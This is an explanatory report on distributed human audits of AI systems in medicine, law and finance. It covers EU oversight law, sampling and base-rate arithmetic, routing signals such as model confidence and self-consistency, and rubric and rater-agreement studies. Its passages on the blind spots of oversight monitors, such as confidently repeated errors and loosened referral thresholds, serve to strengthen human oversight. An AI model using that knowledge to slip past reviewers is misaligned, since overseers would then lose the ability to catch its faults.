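# Distributed Human Audit of AI Systems in High-Risk Domains

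## What a distributed human audit is and what it has to achieve

In a distributed human audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, several people separately judge samples of the system's work, and an organiser combines their verdicts. Organisations use or propose such audits in medicine, mental health, law and finance, where a wrong answer can do serious harm. The auditors might be pharmacists in six hospitals, or solicitors in different firms. They judge each case against a rubric (a written set of criteria) and give their verdicts before they learn anyone else's.

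An "audit node" is one reviewing unit, either a single person or a small team inside one institution. A panel is the set of nodes whose verdicts on a case the organiser combines. "Audit node" is not a standard term, and "node" has other meanings in related work. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an auditing network with human experts as its third tier of auditors, and uses "node" to mean a step in a graph of the AI system's reasoning.

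Human oversight is the established idea closest to a distributed human audit. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned people to the role and trained them for it. The paper adds that oversight often spreads over several people, layers of hierarchy and organisations. A distributed human audit is one way to arrange oversight, in which the auditors judge separately and a rule fixed in advance combines their verdicts into one. The general definition does not specify either feature.

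Several related practices lack one or both of these features. In *WeAudit* (2025), users report harmful outputs of an image generator, and other users check whether each report is clear, relevant and reasonable. The reporters choose what to look at, so their reports cannot be used to estimate how common a fault is. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives a human auditor AI help at every step and pools the findings of many sessions on a dashboard for practitioners. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses no central organiser during the audit. Auditors from different organisations send a platform their own private queries and exchange statistics with their neighbours in a network, which lets each of them estimate the same fairness measure. The calculation does not use human verdicts on individual answers. Whoever commissioned the audit, such as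 a regulator, still has to decide how to combine the outcomes.

### What auditors judge, and when

Auditors can judge a system's outputs or its source weights. An output is what a user receives, such as an answer about whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood thinner. A source weight is how much a given source influences that answer, for example how much the system relies on a hospital guideline or an online forum.

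A correct output does not prove that the weights behind it are sound. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which two models score the stroke risk of a 58-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat. Both return the correct score of 2. One uses the high blood pressure that a doctor recorded in the clinical note. The other does not use the note, but infers high blood pressure from a raised kidney value and skips one of the scoring rules on age. An auditor who sees only the score would pass both models. If the kidney value had been normal, the second model would have missed the high blood pressure and returned the wrong score.

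Review can take place at three moments:

- before release, when auditors try the system on prepared cases and a bad result can stop the launch;
- before an answer takes effect, when a live case waits until an auditor has passed it;
- afterwards, when auditors work through a sample of answers that users already have.

The available remedies depend on when an auditor reviews an answer. An auditor can block an answer only before the patient reads it. After that, someone can send a correction, or developers can reweight the model's sources or retrain it so that the fault does not recur. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish real-time oversight, which changes or halts single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which looks at patterns over days or weeks and leads to redesign or retraining. In their radiology example, a radiologist who spots a false finding corrects that one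 patient's report. A clinical lead who sees the same error recur suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports the error to the vendor. One person can hold both roles.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) separates three levels of review: the behaviour of the model itself, the technical and organisational systems around it, and the governance processes that authorise and constrain its use. An auditor at the governance level may ask whether a safety committee met and who signed the release. A distributed human audit belongs mainly at the model level and does not review company procedures, though it extends partly into the surrounding system where a separate search component picks the sources. Model-level review examines the source of the risk directly, but its findings go out of date quickly because models change and users find new ways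 to prompt them. A panel's verdict on one version is therefore weak evidence about a version released months later.

### What makes a domain high-risk

A human audit is worth its cost when a wrong answer could cause severe or hard-to-undo harm, nobody learns quickly whether the answer was right, and the person who receives the answer cannot check it.

European law has criteria close to two of these. *Article 7 amendments to Annex III*, the part of the EU's AI Act on extending its list of high-risk uses, lists how easily someone can correct or reverse an outcome. It also lists whether the people at risk depend on the outcome, and whether their knowledge, age or circumstances put them in a weak position towards the organisation that runs the system. Another criterion, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is the intensity of the harm and the number of people it can reach.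 Users seem to weigh reversibility similarly. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites a case study in which many users saw value in AI agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks but distrusted them with complex medical and financial decisions, especially where nobody could correct an error.

The lack of quick ground truth shapes the audit more than anything else, though it is not among those criteria. A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. A patient who follows poor advice on a slow-acting drug may fall ill months later without anyone tracing the illness to the advice. Sometimes even an expert cannot supply the answer on the spot. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a legal commentary by Htin, gives the example of a tool that hospitals buy because it finds tumours in patterns no human eye can see, so the clinician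 who has to verify its findings cannot do so by sight. Where no answer key exists, the judgement of several experts has to stand in for one, which is the main reason to have a panel.

### What European law requires of human overseers

"High-risk" also has a legal meaning. The AI Act attaches duties to systems for the sensitive uses in its Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to systems that fall under the product laws in its Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. Its rule on human oversight is Article 14. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must also supply it in such a way that the overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

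- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the nearest thing in Article 14 to a panel, with two reviewers and a quorum (the number of votes a verdict needs) of two. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is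 disproportionate under EU or national law.

The rule guarantees a second check but little independence between the two people doing the checking. According to recital 73 of the Act, they may come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. Adding a second person can even weaken the check. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight planning template to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two formally designated overseers, and concluded that the roles needed clearer definition.

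Article 14 sets no number of cases to review, no sampling method and no minimum accuracy for an overseer. Htin objects that laws of this type require a human to be present but do nothing to ensure that person is able to oversee the system, so the overseer becomes a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for the machine. His example is the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, after a self-driving Uber car failed to classify her correctly. Uber reached a civil settlement with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The objection is only half right about the AI Act, because Article 14 lists the abilities that overseers need but provides no test of whether they have them. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, governance specialists make a milder version of the point. They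 say that oversight depends on the overseer's AI literacy, training and authority, and that it cannot address every risk.

These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the start at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Its preamble cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the change. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, calls the new schedule the most important change in practical terms. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly from that date, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hospital that sets up a panel in late 2026 therefore does so before Article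 14 applies.

Some countries outside Europe have acted sooner. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, an opinion piece, describes a Vietnamese law, in force since March 2026, that forbids obstructing or disabling the mechanisms by which humans control AI. Malaysia has proposed a right to human review by someone with the authority and competence to override the AI system.

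### A running example: 2,000 reviews for 100,000 answers

For Gaube and colleagues, oversight is effective when it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The number of cases reviewed is weak evidence that it does.

Suppose the service answers 100,000 questions about medication a week, and 1,000 of its answers are harmful. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are actually faulty, is then 1%. The panel has time to review 2,000 answers. If the organiser draws them at random and gives each to one auditor, the sample will contain about 20 harmful answers and 1,980 sound ones.

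Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an observer has to pick out a real warning sign from a background of harmless variation. Two numbers describe how well an auditor does it. Sensitivity is the share of faulty cases that the auditor flags, and specificity is the share of sound cases that the auditor passes. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, the week looks like this:

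| | Harmful answers | Sound answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 99 | 113 |
| Passed | 6 | 1,881 | 1,887 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Only 14 of the 113 flags are right, about one in eight. The auditor is not careless: a 5% error rate on sound answers is low, but there are 99 sound answers for every harmful one. In general, with base rate p, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp:

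share of flags that are right = p × Se / (p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp))

At a base rate of 10%, about three in five of the same auditor's flags would be correct. At 1%, specificity would have to rise to about 0.993 for even half the flags to be correct. If a flag blocks an answer, each of the 99 false alarms also makes a patient wait for sound information.

The share of correct verdicts is a poor guide here. This auditor is right about 1,895 of the 2,000 answers, or just under 95%, while someone who passed every answer without reading it would be right about 99% of them.

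Measured against the whole week, the audit finds 14 of 1,000 harmful answers. It misses 6 in the sample, and 980 never reach an auditor. A random audit of this size is therefore close to useless as a safety net, and its better use is as a measuring instrument. Even then the raw count misleads, because 113 flags in 2,000 suggest a fault rate of 5.65%, more than five times the truth. An organiser who knows the auditor's error rates can correct for them:

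estimated base rate = (flag rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.0565 − 0.05) / 0.65 = 0.01

The correction recovers the 1%, but it is fragile. Chance variation in one week's sample leaves a 95% interval from zero to roughly 2.6%. If the auditor's true specificity is 0.94 but the organiser believes it is 0.95, the estimate rises to about 2.5%, more than double the correct figure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* argues more broadly that when humans are in the loop, as users or as auditors, their intent makes the model's behaviour harder to discern and the audit less reliable.

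Published figures on human review often give only part of the table. The World Economic Forum piece reports, second-hand, a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those overrides. This share of correct overrides, the counterpart of the one in eight above, is impressive, but it does not measure the radiologists' sensitivity, because a blood clot that both the tool and the radiologist missed produces no override.

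### Agreement is not accuracy

Sensitivity and specificity can be calculated only if someone knows which answers were harmful. When nobody does, organisers tend instead to measure how often the auditors agree. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of cases on which two auditors give the same verdict. But two auditors who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance.

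Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement Po with the agreement Pe that the raters' habits alone would produce:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two raters agree on 74% of cases and each passes half of them, the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48. If each passes 80%, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. A figure for raw agreement among experts therefore means little without the share of cases they passed, because the same 74% can reflect moderate agreement or very little.

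Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for chance and also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. For scores on a scale, such as harm from 1 to 10, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases rather than from rater differences or noise.

A low kappa does not prove that the auditors are bad. If two auditors with the abilities in the running example review the same random sample and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on about 90% of the answers. Yet their kappa will be only about 0.08, because harmful answers are so rare that the auditors would agree on 89% by chance.

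A high kappa does not prove that the auditors are good, either. Auditors who learned the same outdated dose limit will pass the same dangerous answers. Such correlated errors, mistakes that fall on the same cases, raise agreement without improving accuracy. If both auditors in the example made exactly the same mistakes, their kappa would be a perfect 1, but seven out of eight of their flags would still be wrong.

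## Choosing which cases the auditors see

If a panel can read only 2,000 of 100,000 answers, much of what the audit can find depends on which 2,000 it reads. Routing is the rule for choosing which cases go to human auditors and which auditors review each case. The organiser can send the auditors everything, draw cases at random, select them by set criteria, or combine these methods.

### Everything, a random sample or a rule

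Reviewing every output suits a system with few outputs and grave errors. At 100,000 answers a week, full review would take fifty times the panel's staff. The auditor in the running example, who catches 70% of harmful answers and passes 95% of sound ones, would correctly flag 700 answers and wrongly flag 4,950. Full review is also limited by the reviewers' own accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that audit patient records, and assumed that human reviewers get 90% of the cases sent to them right. Under that assumption, no routing policy it tested could exceed 90% reliability, even one that sent every case to a human.

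A random sample gives every answer the same known chance of selection. As the running example showed, it is better for measuring the base rate than for catching harm. In a stratified sample, the organiser divides the answers into groups, such as those about blood thinners and the rest, and draws at random from each group, often at different rates.

Under a selection rule, auditors review every case with a given property, such as any answer that mentions a dose for a child. With a good rule, they find far more harm per review than with random selection. Their results do not carry over to the answers the rule left out, because those answers lack the property.

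### What each routing signal misses

Topic is the easiest signal to explain. The organiser lists dangerous subjects, and every answer on them goes to a pharmacist. The list misses harm on subjects nobody thought to include, and it works only if software labels the topics correctly. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested eight set-ups of OpenAI's GPT-4o on sorting questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. About 24% of the questions received different labels in different set-ups. In one of those questions, an MP asked for support for women facing violence at home and described a local refuge in financial crisis. Three set-ups labelled it social welfare and five labelled it law and crime, so a rule that sent social welfare questions to a specialist would have missed it with those five.

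A severity rule picks the answers where a mistake would do the most damage. It ignores how likely a mistake is, so auditors may spend their week on correct answers about dangerous drugs. It also misses small harms that recur often. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, found a similar skew in simulations of choosing American tax returns for audit. Methods that recovered more money tended to pick high earners over low earners. One family of methods, which gave extra weight to returns on which the model's predictions varied widely, audited even more high earners without recovering more money. Chatrath and colleagues suggest treating severity as a separate limit, such as a cap on the probability of a named severe event, alongside the general reliability target.

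Model uncertainty is a more direct signal, since it is meant to track errors. The simplest method is to ask the system how confident it is in each answer and send the least confident answers to a human. Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI data company Scale AI, tested this on 16 systems and 750 clinical cases. They measured how well confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The systems scored between 0.56 and 0.71, and the more accurate systems did not score higher. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a 76% reliability target, humans would have to review 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 29.6% for Sonnet 5. These shares assume that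 reviewers succeed 90% of the time, a rate the study did not measure.

The signal misses confident errors. Google's Gemini models output a confidence score of 100% on up to 73% of the cases, and no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

The organiser can also ask the system the same question several times and send the case to an auditor if the answers differ in meaning. This avoids relying on the system's assessment of its own answers, but it fails when the system repeats the same mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question and tested a standard measure of how much the answers varied. For the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the measure had an AUROC of 0.88 against errors that varied between runs, but only 0.46 against errors that every run repeated. Larger models made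 fewer varying errors, but repeated errors held steady or rose slightly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similarly weak AUROC of 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions, which models learn and then state confidently.

Those models are old, and reasoning, which is now common, may make the problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 models of two sizes with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one multiple-choice test, the probability of a match rose from 0.60 to 0.75 for the smaller model. Reasoning also reduced errors, and the share of problems the models mostly got wrong fell by a factor of 2.7. An organiser who reruns a reasoning model can therefore expect the model to make fewer errors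 and this signal to miss a larger share of them. The tests used mathematics and exam questions, so the size of the effect on medical advice is unknown.

A second model from another developer is probably a better check than rerunning the first model. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error as a Qwen model on only 9.6% of the questions where the Qwen model kept repeating an error.

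User complaints take the auditors no effort to collect, and they can reveal harms that nobody predicted. But a patient who cannot judge an answer about drug interactions has no reason to complain about it, and any complaint comes after the patient has read the answer. The nearest evidence comes from social media. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, and reports only a weak correlation between that share and confirmed user reports. Users under-report many harms, some do not report content they went looking for, and rare categories produce too few reports to track.

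Combining the signals helps, but none of them will flag a harmful answer if the topic is routine, the system gives the same answer confidently on every run, and the wording is plausible enough for the patient to believe.

### How the system's configuration changes what reviewers see

British government guidance describes sending uncertain or sensitive outputs to trained reviewers. Yorke's study shows that such a rule leaves much unspecified. The study compared how eight AI set-ups and human coders assigned topics to 1,200 questions that MPs asked the prime minister between 1997 and 2008. The set-ups differed in details such as whether the prompt contained examples, asked for reasoning or named the historical period. All eight agreed with the human coders at similar rates, from 68.2% to 70.3%.

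Yorke then applied the same routing rule to all eight, referring any output with a score below 0.99. The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at a chosen point in its output. The share of outputs referred for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

The rule was useful in the default set-up, where it referred 36.0% of outputs and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, against 69.6% overall. It made almost no difference when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. It then referred 0.9% of outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 68.7%, against 68.5% overall. Nearly every score in that set-up was close to one, including those of wrong labels. A likely cause is that the model wrote its reasoning first, so the procedure may have read the score before the model reached its final answer.

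Selecting the questions on which the set-ups disagreed would still have missed many cases where their labels differed from the human one. All eight set-ups agreed on 908 questions, and on 191 of those, about one in five, the human label was different.

The study covers one task and one model, and Yorke calls it exploratory. No reviewer saw the hypothetical referrals, so the study provides no evidence on what reviewers would have caught. The human labels are judgements and may sometimes be wrong. The method of extracting the score may explain the result, so the result does not show that reasoning makes models more confident in general.

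Even so, it shows that a fixed threshold does not keep the number of referrals stable. At 100,000 answers a week, the two extremes would mean 900 or 41,000 referrals. After every change to the prompt, the model or the scoring code, an organiser should therefore measure the share of answers referred and the accuracy of the rest, which requires auditors to read some of the unreferred answers.

### Mixing marked and unmarked cases

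Suppose a filter built from these signals marks 5,000 of the week's 100,000 answers, including 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The organiser assigns 1,500 of the 2,000 reviews to marked answers and 500 to unmarked ones, choosing answers at random within each group.

| | Answers | Harmful | Reviewed | Harmful among reviewed | Each reviewed case counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 5,000 | 800 | 1,500 | 240 | 3.3 |
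| Unmarked | 95,000 | 200 | 500 | about 1 | 190 |

The auditors now see about 241 harmful answers, compared with 20 in a purely random sample. At a sensitivity of 0.70, they flag about 169 of them instead of 14. About two in three of their flags are correct, up from one in eight.

The raw share of harmful answers in this sample, 12%, is twelve times the true rate. To correct it, the organiser divides each find by its chance of selection, so that it counts for all the answers it stands for. If the auditors make no mistakes and find one harmful answer among the unmarked cases:

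estimated harmful answers = 240 × (5,000 / 1,500) + 1 × (95,000 / 500) = 800 + 190 = 990

The one harmful answer found among the unmarked answers accounts for almost a fifth of the estimate. About one week in three, the auditors will find none there and the estimate will drop to 800; if they find two, it will rise to 1,180. The standard error, a measure of the typical chance variation, is about 200 answers, only slightly below the 220 for a purely random sample. Reviewing 600 marked and 1,400 unmarked answers would make the estimate more precise, cutting the standard error to about 135, but the auditors would then see only about 99 harmful answers.

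Auditors' mistakes also matter more in the unmarked group. At a specificity of 0.95, the 500 unmarked reviews produce about 25 false alarms. Each counts as 190 answers, so together they would falsely add some 4,700 harmful answers to the estimate. Somebody should therefore recheck every answer flagged in the unmarked group before it enters the estimate. Similarly, when the measured rate jumps at Pinterest, subject experts recheck the flagged items that most affect it before the company accepts the change as real.

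Pinterest's system replaces the two groups with a sliding scale:

chance of selection ∝ views × (risk score^γ + ε)

The exponent γ sets how strongly the risk score tilts the sample, and the small constant ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. A language model does most of the labelling, but the arithmetic is the same for human auditors. In production, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as with sampling by views alone. In their simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few low-risk items with enormous weights dominated the estimate.

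### Why a random part must always stay

The organiser needs the 500 unmarked reviews to find out that the filter misses 200 harmful answers a week, even though 499 of those reviews will probably be of sound answers. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that online platforms should report recall, the share of all harmful content that their filters catch. Here recall is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The organiser can count the 800 from marked cases, but has to estimate the other 200 from a sample of what the filter let through.

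Random selection also protects the estimate from bias when the filter gets worse. Dobi and colleagues simulated a risk score that gradually lost its power to separate violations from harmless content. The interval widened by up to 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. Wei and colleagues likewise found that a poor classifier makes a stratified estimate less efficient without biasing it. Both results depend on every answer having some chance of selection.

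Selecting cases can make a system look better as well as worse. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long kept the two purposes apart. It audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately audits returns that look risky. The random audits also supply training data for one of its risk-scoring systems, including examples of errors the system would otherwise miss. Henderson and colleagues used IRS data from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one programme could do both jobs. Always picking the riskiest returns brought in good revenue but badly biased the estimate of unpaid tax. Adding even a little random selection removed much of the bias, but wasn't guaranteed to remove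 all of it. Their own method gives riskier returns a higher but known chance of selection. It guarantees an unbiased estimate at similar revenue, but with more variation from year to year.

Critics object that random tax audits burden people who have paid what they owe. The objection is weaker for AI answers, because reviewing a sound answer takes an auditor's time but does not burden the patient if the review takes place after release.

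### What a clean sample proves

If the auditors find no fault in n randomly drawn cases, the organiser can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. It follows because, if the true fault rate is p, the chance of finding no fault in n cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

Showing that a system's fault rate is under 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 clean cases if the auditors catch every fault. If they catch only 70%, the bound becomes 3/(0.7 × n), and the number of cases rises to about 4,300. At 2,000 reviews a week, that takes more than two weeks, and the system must stay unchanged throughout. Flags also need a second check, and a case counts as clean if no flag survives it, because auditors with a specificity of 0.95 would raise about 150 false alarms on 3,000 sound answers.

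Under the rule, the fault rate among unmarked answers could still be 0.6%, or 570 harmful answers a week, even if the auditors find no fault in the 500 they review.

When auditors do find faults, an exact binomial calculation replaces the rule. Chatrath and colleagues used one to decide whether a system had met its reliability target. The model GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% against a target of 76%, but it did not qualify because the lower end of its confidence interval was 72.5%.

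### When volume outruns staff

The filter in the example marks 5,000 answers a week. If every marked answer had to wait for an auditor and the panel cleared 2,000 a week, the queue would grow by 3,000 a week. After four weeks, 12,000 answers would be waiting, which is six weeks' work for the panel.

Referrals to human review obviously increase when a system gains users, but they can also multiply suddenly when a prompt changes, as in Yorke's experiment, or when the standard becomes stricter. When Chatrath and colleagues raised the reliability target from 76% to 85%, every system needed human review of more than 90% of its cases.

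If answers do not have to wait for review, rising volume may create no visible backlog, but it reduces the share of answers reviewed. If volume doubles to 200,000 and the panel still reads 2,000, the share falls from 2% to 1%. A random sample of that size measures the fault rate about as precisely as before, but roughly twice as many harmful answers go unseen. Random reviews are the easiest to cut because they find the fewest faults. At the original volume, reducing the unmarked reviews from 500 to 100 would make each one represent 950 answers, and finding no faults in those 100 would rule out only fault rates above about 3%. Henderson and colleagues report that the IRS has been shrinking its random audits and is under pressure to cut them further.

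Falling review time is another sign. Two thousand reviews at six minutes each take 200 hours. If the panel completes 3,000 in the same time, each review takes an average of four minutes. Practice or easier cases may explain part of the drop. Seeded cases can show whether the auditors' sensitivity has also fallen.

An organiser can also shorten the queue by loosening the filter's threshold so that it flags fewer answers. Auditors then find fewer faults, which on a chart looks the same as the system becoming safer. Readers can tell the two apart if the organiser keeps a dated record of every threshold change next to the estimate from the random sample.

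## Recruiting auditors and writing the rubric

In the running example, every auditor had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. In a real audit, both figures depend on who the auditors are and on how clearly the rubric defines a fault.

### Experts, trained generalists or affected laypeople

Domain experts can see faults that the text does not reveal. A pharmacist knows that an ordinary dose of ibuprofen can injure someone with kidney disease, even if the answer never mentions kidneys. But experts are scarce and expensive, and they do not always agree. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 replies offering emotional support. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how well a reply soothed the person, but only 0.40 on a quality labeled "endorse".

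Trained generalists cost less than experts, and they can do the work when the text and the rubric contain everything needed for the judgement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had new coders relabel texts from three studies that experts had already labelled, and found no evidence that the new coders disagreed with the experts more than with one another. Agreement among the experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts that language models labelled differently from one another, so expertise did not resolve the hard cases.

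Recruiting junior professionals as auditors is a compromise. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared how 90 mostly junior doctors and 45 senior doctors marked the same medical answers, and describes the agreement between the two groups as substantial but uneven.

Affected laypeople can judge things that experts have to guess, such as whether a patient would understand an answer or feel insulted by it. They usually cannot check the medical facts, so an organiser can divide the rubric between the two groups. For example, a pharmacist can check whether a warning about ibuprofen is correct, and someone who takes blood thinners can report whether the answer makes clear what to do next.

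Laypeople can also help write a rubric that they will not apply themselves. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Before settling the rubric, the team took comments for 60 days from clinicians, developers, advocacy groups and people with lived experience. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to include people other than clinicians: if only clinicians take part, they alone decide what a correct response is.

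### Questions that auditors can answer from the text

"Does the answer warn that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding when taken with a blood thinner?" is a better rubric question than "Is this answer safe?" because an auditor can point to the sentence that answers it. With the broader question, each pharmacist has to decide what "safe" means.

Belli and colleagues built their rubric from up to 35 questions of the second kind, mostly yes/no, grouped into five dimensions such as whether the chatbot guides the user to human care. Within each dimension, the questions about the most severe faults come first. The first fault the rater finds determines the rating for that dimension, and the rater skips the remaining questions. The record therefore shows which behaviour determined the rating, but omits any lesser faults further down the list.

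Some evidence suggests that narrow questions help. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared an automated grader with six health experts. When yes/no criteria replaced a set of general principles, the intraclass correlation between grader and experts rose from 0.291 to 0.876. That correlation measures how well software matched people, so the gain in agreement between two human auditors could be much smaller.

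Narrow questions can also miss faults that no question covers. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that more specific rubrics better separated correct medical answers from ones with invented content. But when the researchers planted errors in medical answers, rubric scores missed some of them, and targeted criteria recovered only a part. A rubric therefore needs a final open question where the auditor can report any other fault.

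Relying on a single author for the rubric is also a risk. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians each wrote their own rubrics for the same cases, and each rubric produced a ranking of ten AI outputs. The median rank correlation between two clinicians' rubrics was 0.38 to 0.43. Ignoring ties, this means that two rubrics ranked about 70% of pairs of outputs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

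Organisers use severity levels to decide what to do about a fault. The VERA-MH rubric has "Best Practice", "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm" and "High Potential for Harm", plus "Not Relevant" for conversations without signs of risk. More levels leave more room for auditors to disagree. Two annotators in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classified how far a chatbot backed down when a user contradicted it, and much of their disagreement was about degree. Merging neighbouring categories raised their agreement on that question to a kappa of 0.67. An extra level is worth the added disagreement only if it leads to a different action, such as blocking an answer instead of correcting it later.

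### Training, calibration and revision

Auditors learn a rubric from training cases, which are worked examples with an agreed rating and the reason for it. They learn the most from borderline examples, since almost anyone can rate the obvious ones.

In a calibration round, auditors rate the same cases separately, compare their results and then rate again. For *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven annotators coded a shared set of chatbot responses on 20 attributes, discussed their disagreements in a workshop and coded again. The researchers measured each annotator's improvement against the ratings of three experts. This outside standard matters because annotators can agree on a wrong rating after discussing it. The second round should also include new cases, because otherwise better scores may only show that the auditors remember the discussion.

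Disagreements between auditors show which clauses of the rubric need revision, but making a clause clearer can also make it worse. Suppose pharmacists disagree about "a dangerous dose", and the organiser changes it to "a dose above the adult maximum". They will now agree, but they will also pass an adult dose recommended for a child. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found a similar problem with AI models as judges. Rewriting the disputed clauses of a rubric brought the models closer to one another but no closer to human raters. Rewriting undisputed clauses, as a control, gave slightly better agreement with humans, though the difference could be due to chance.

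After each revision of the rubric, auditors should re-rate some old cases under the new wording. Otherwise, a stricter rubric will make the system seem more dangerous even if it hasn't changed. A new check is also needed when the system changes, because Jafari and colleagues found that the amount of disagreement, and the questions it fell on, varied with the model that wrote the responses.

### Two panels with opposite results

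Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. They chose psychiatrists who differed in specialty, theoretical orientation and the patients they treated. After a 90-minute calibration session, each psychiatrist rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and severity of potential harm.

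Agreement was poor on all eight factors. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The lowest correlation was for boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot states its limits and role. Krippendorff's alpha for that factor was −0.203. Alpha falls below zero when scores for the same response differ more than scores picked at random from the whole set, which can happen when one rater is consistently stricter than the others. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A scored 4.

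In the study by Jafari and colleagues, disagreement among the three raters was high on several of the gravest topics. Ratings lay on average 0.602 points from the raters' mean for responses about hallucinations and 0.598 for those about suicidal thoughts, against 0.461 for those about attention deficit disorder. For comparison, ratings of 4, 4 and 5 lie on average 0.44 points from their mean. Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm, but their figure for hallucinations is slightly higher.

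In interviews after the rating, each psychiatrist described a different priority. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone and was lenient about the rest. Expert B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a cold response may drive away a person who needs help. Expert C emphasised cultural context and wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, while Expert A thought it enough for a response to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement came from coherent but incompatible clinical outlooks, and that better measurement could not remove it.

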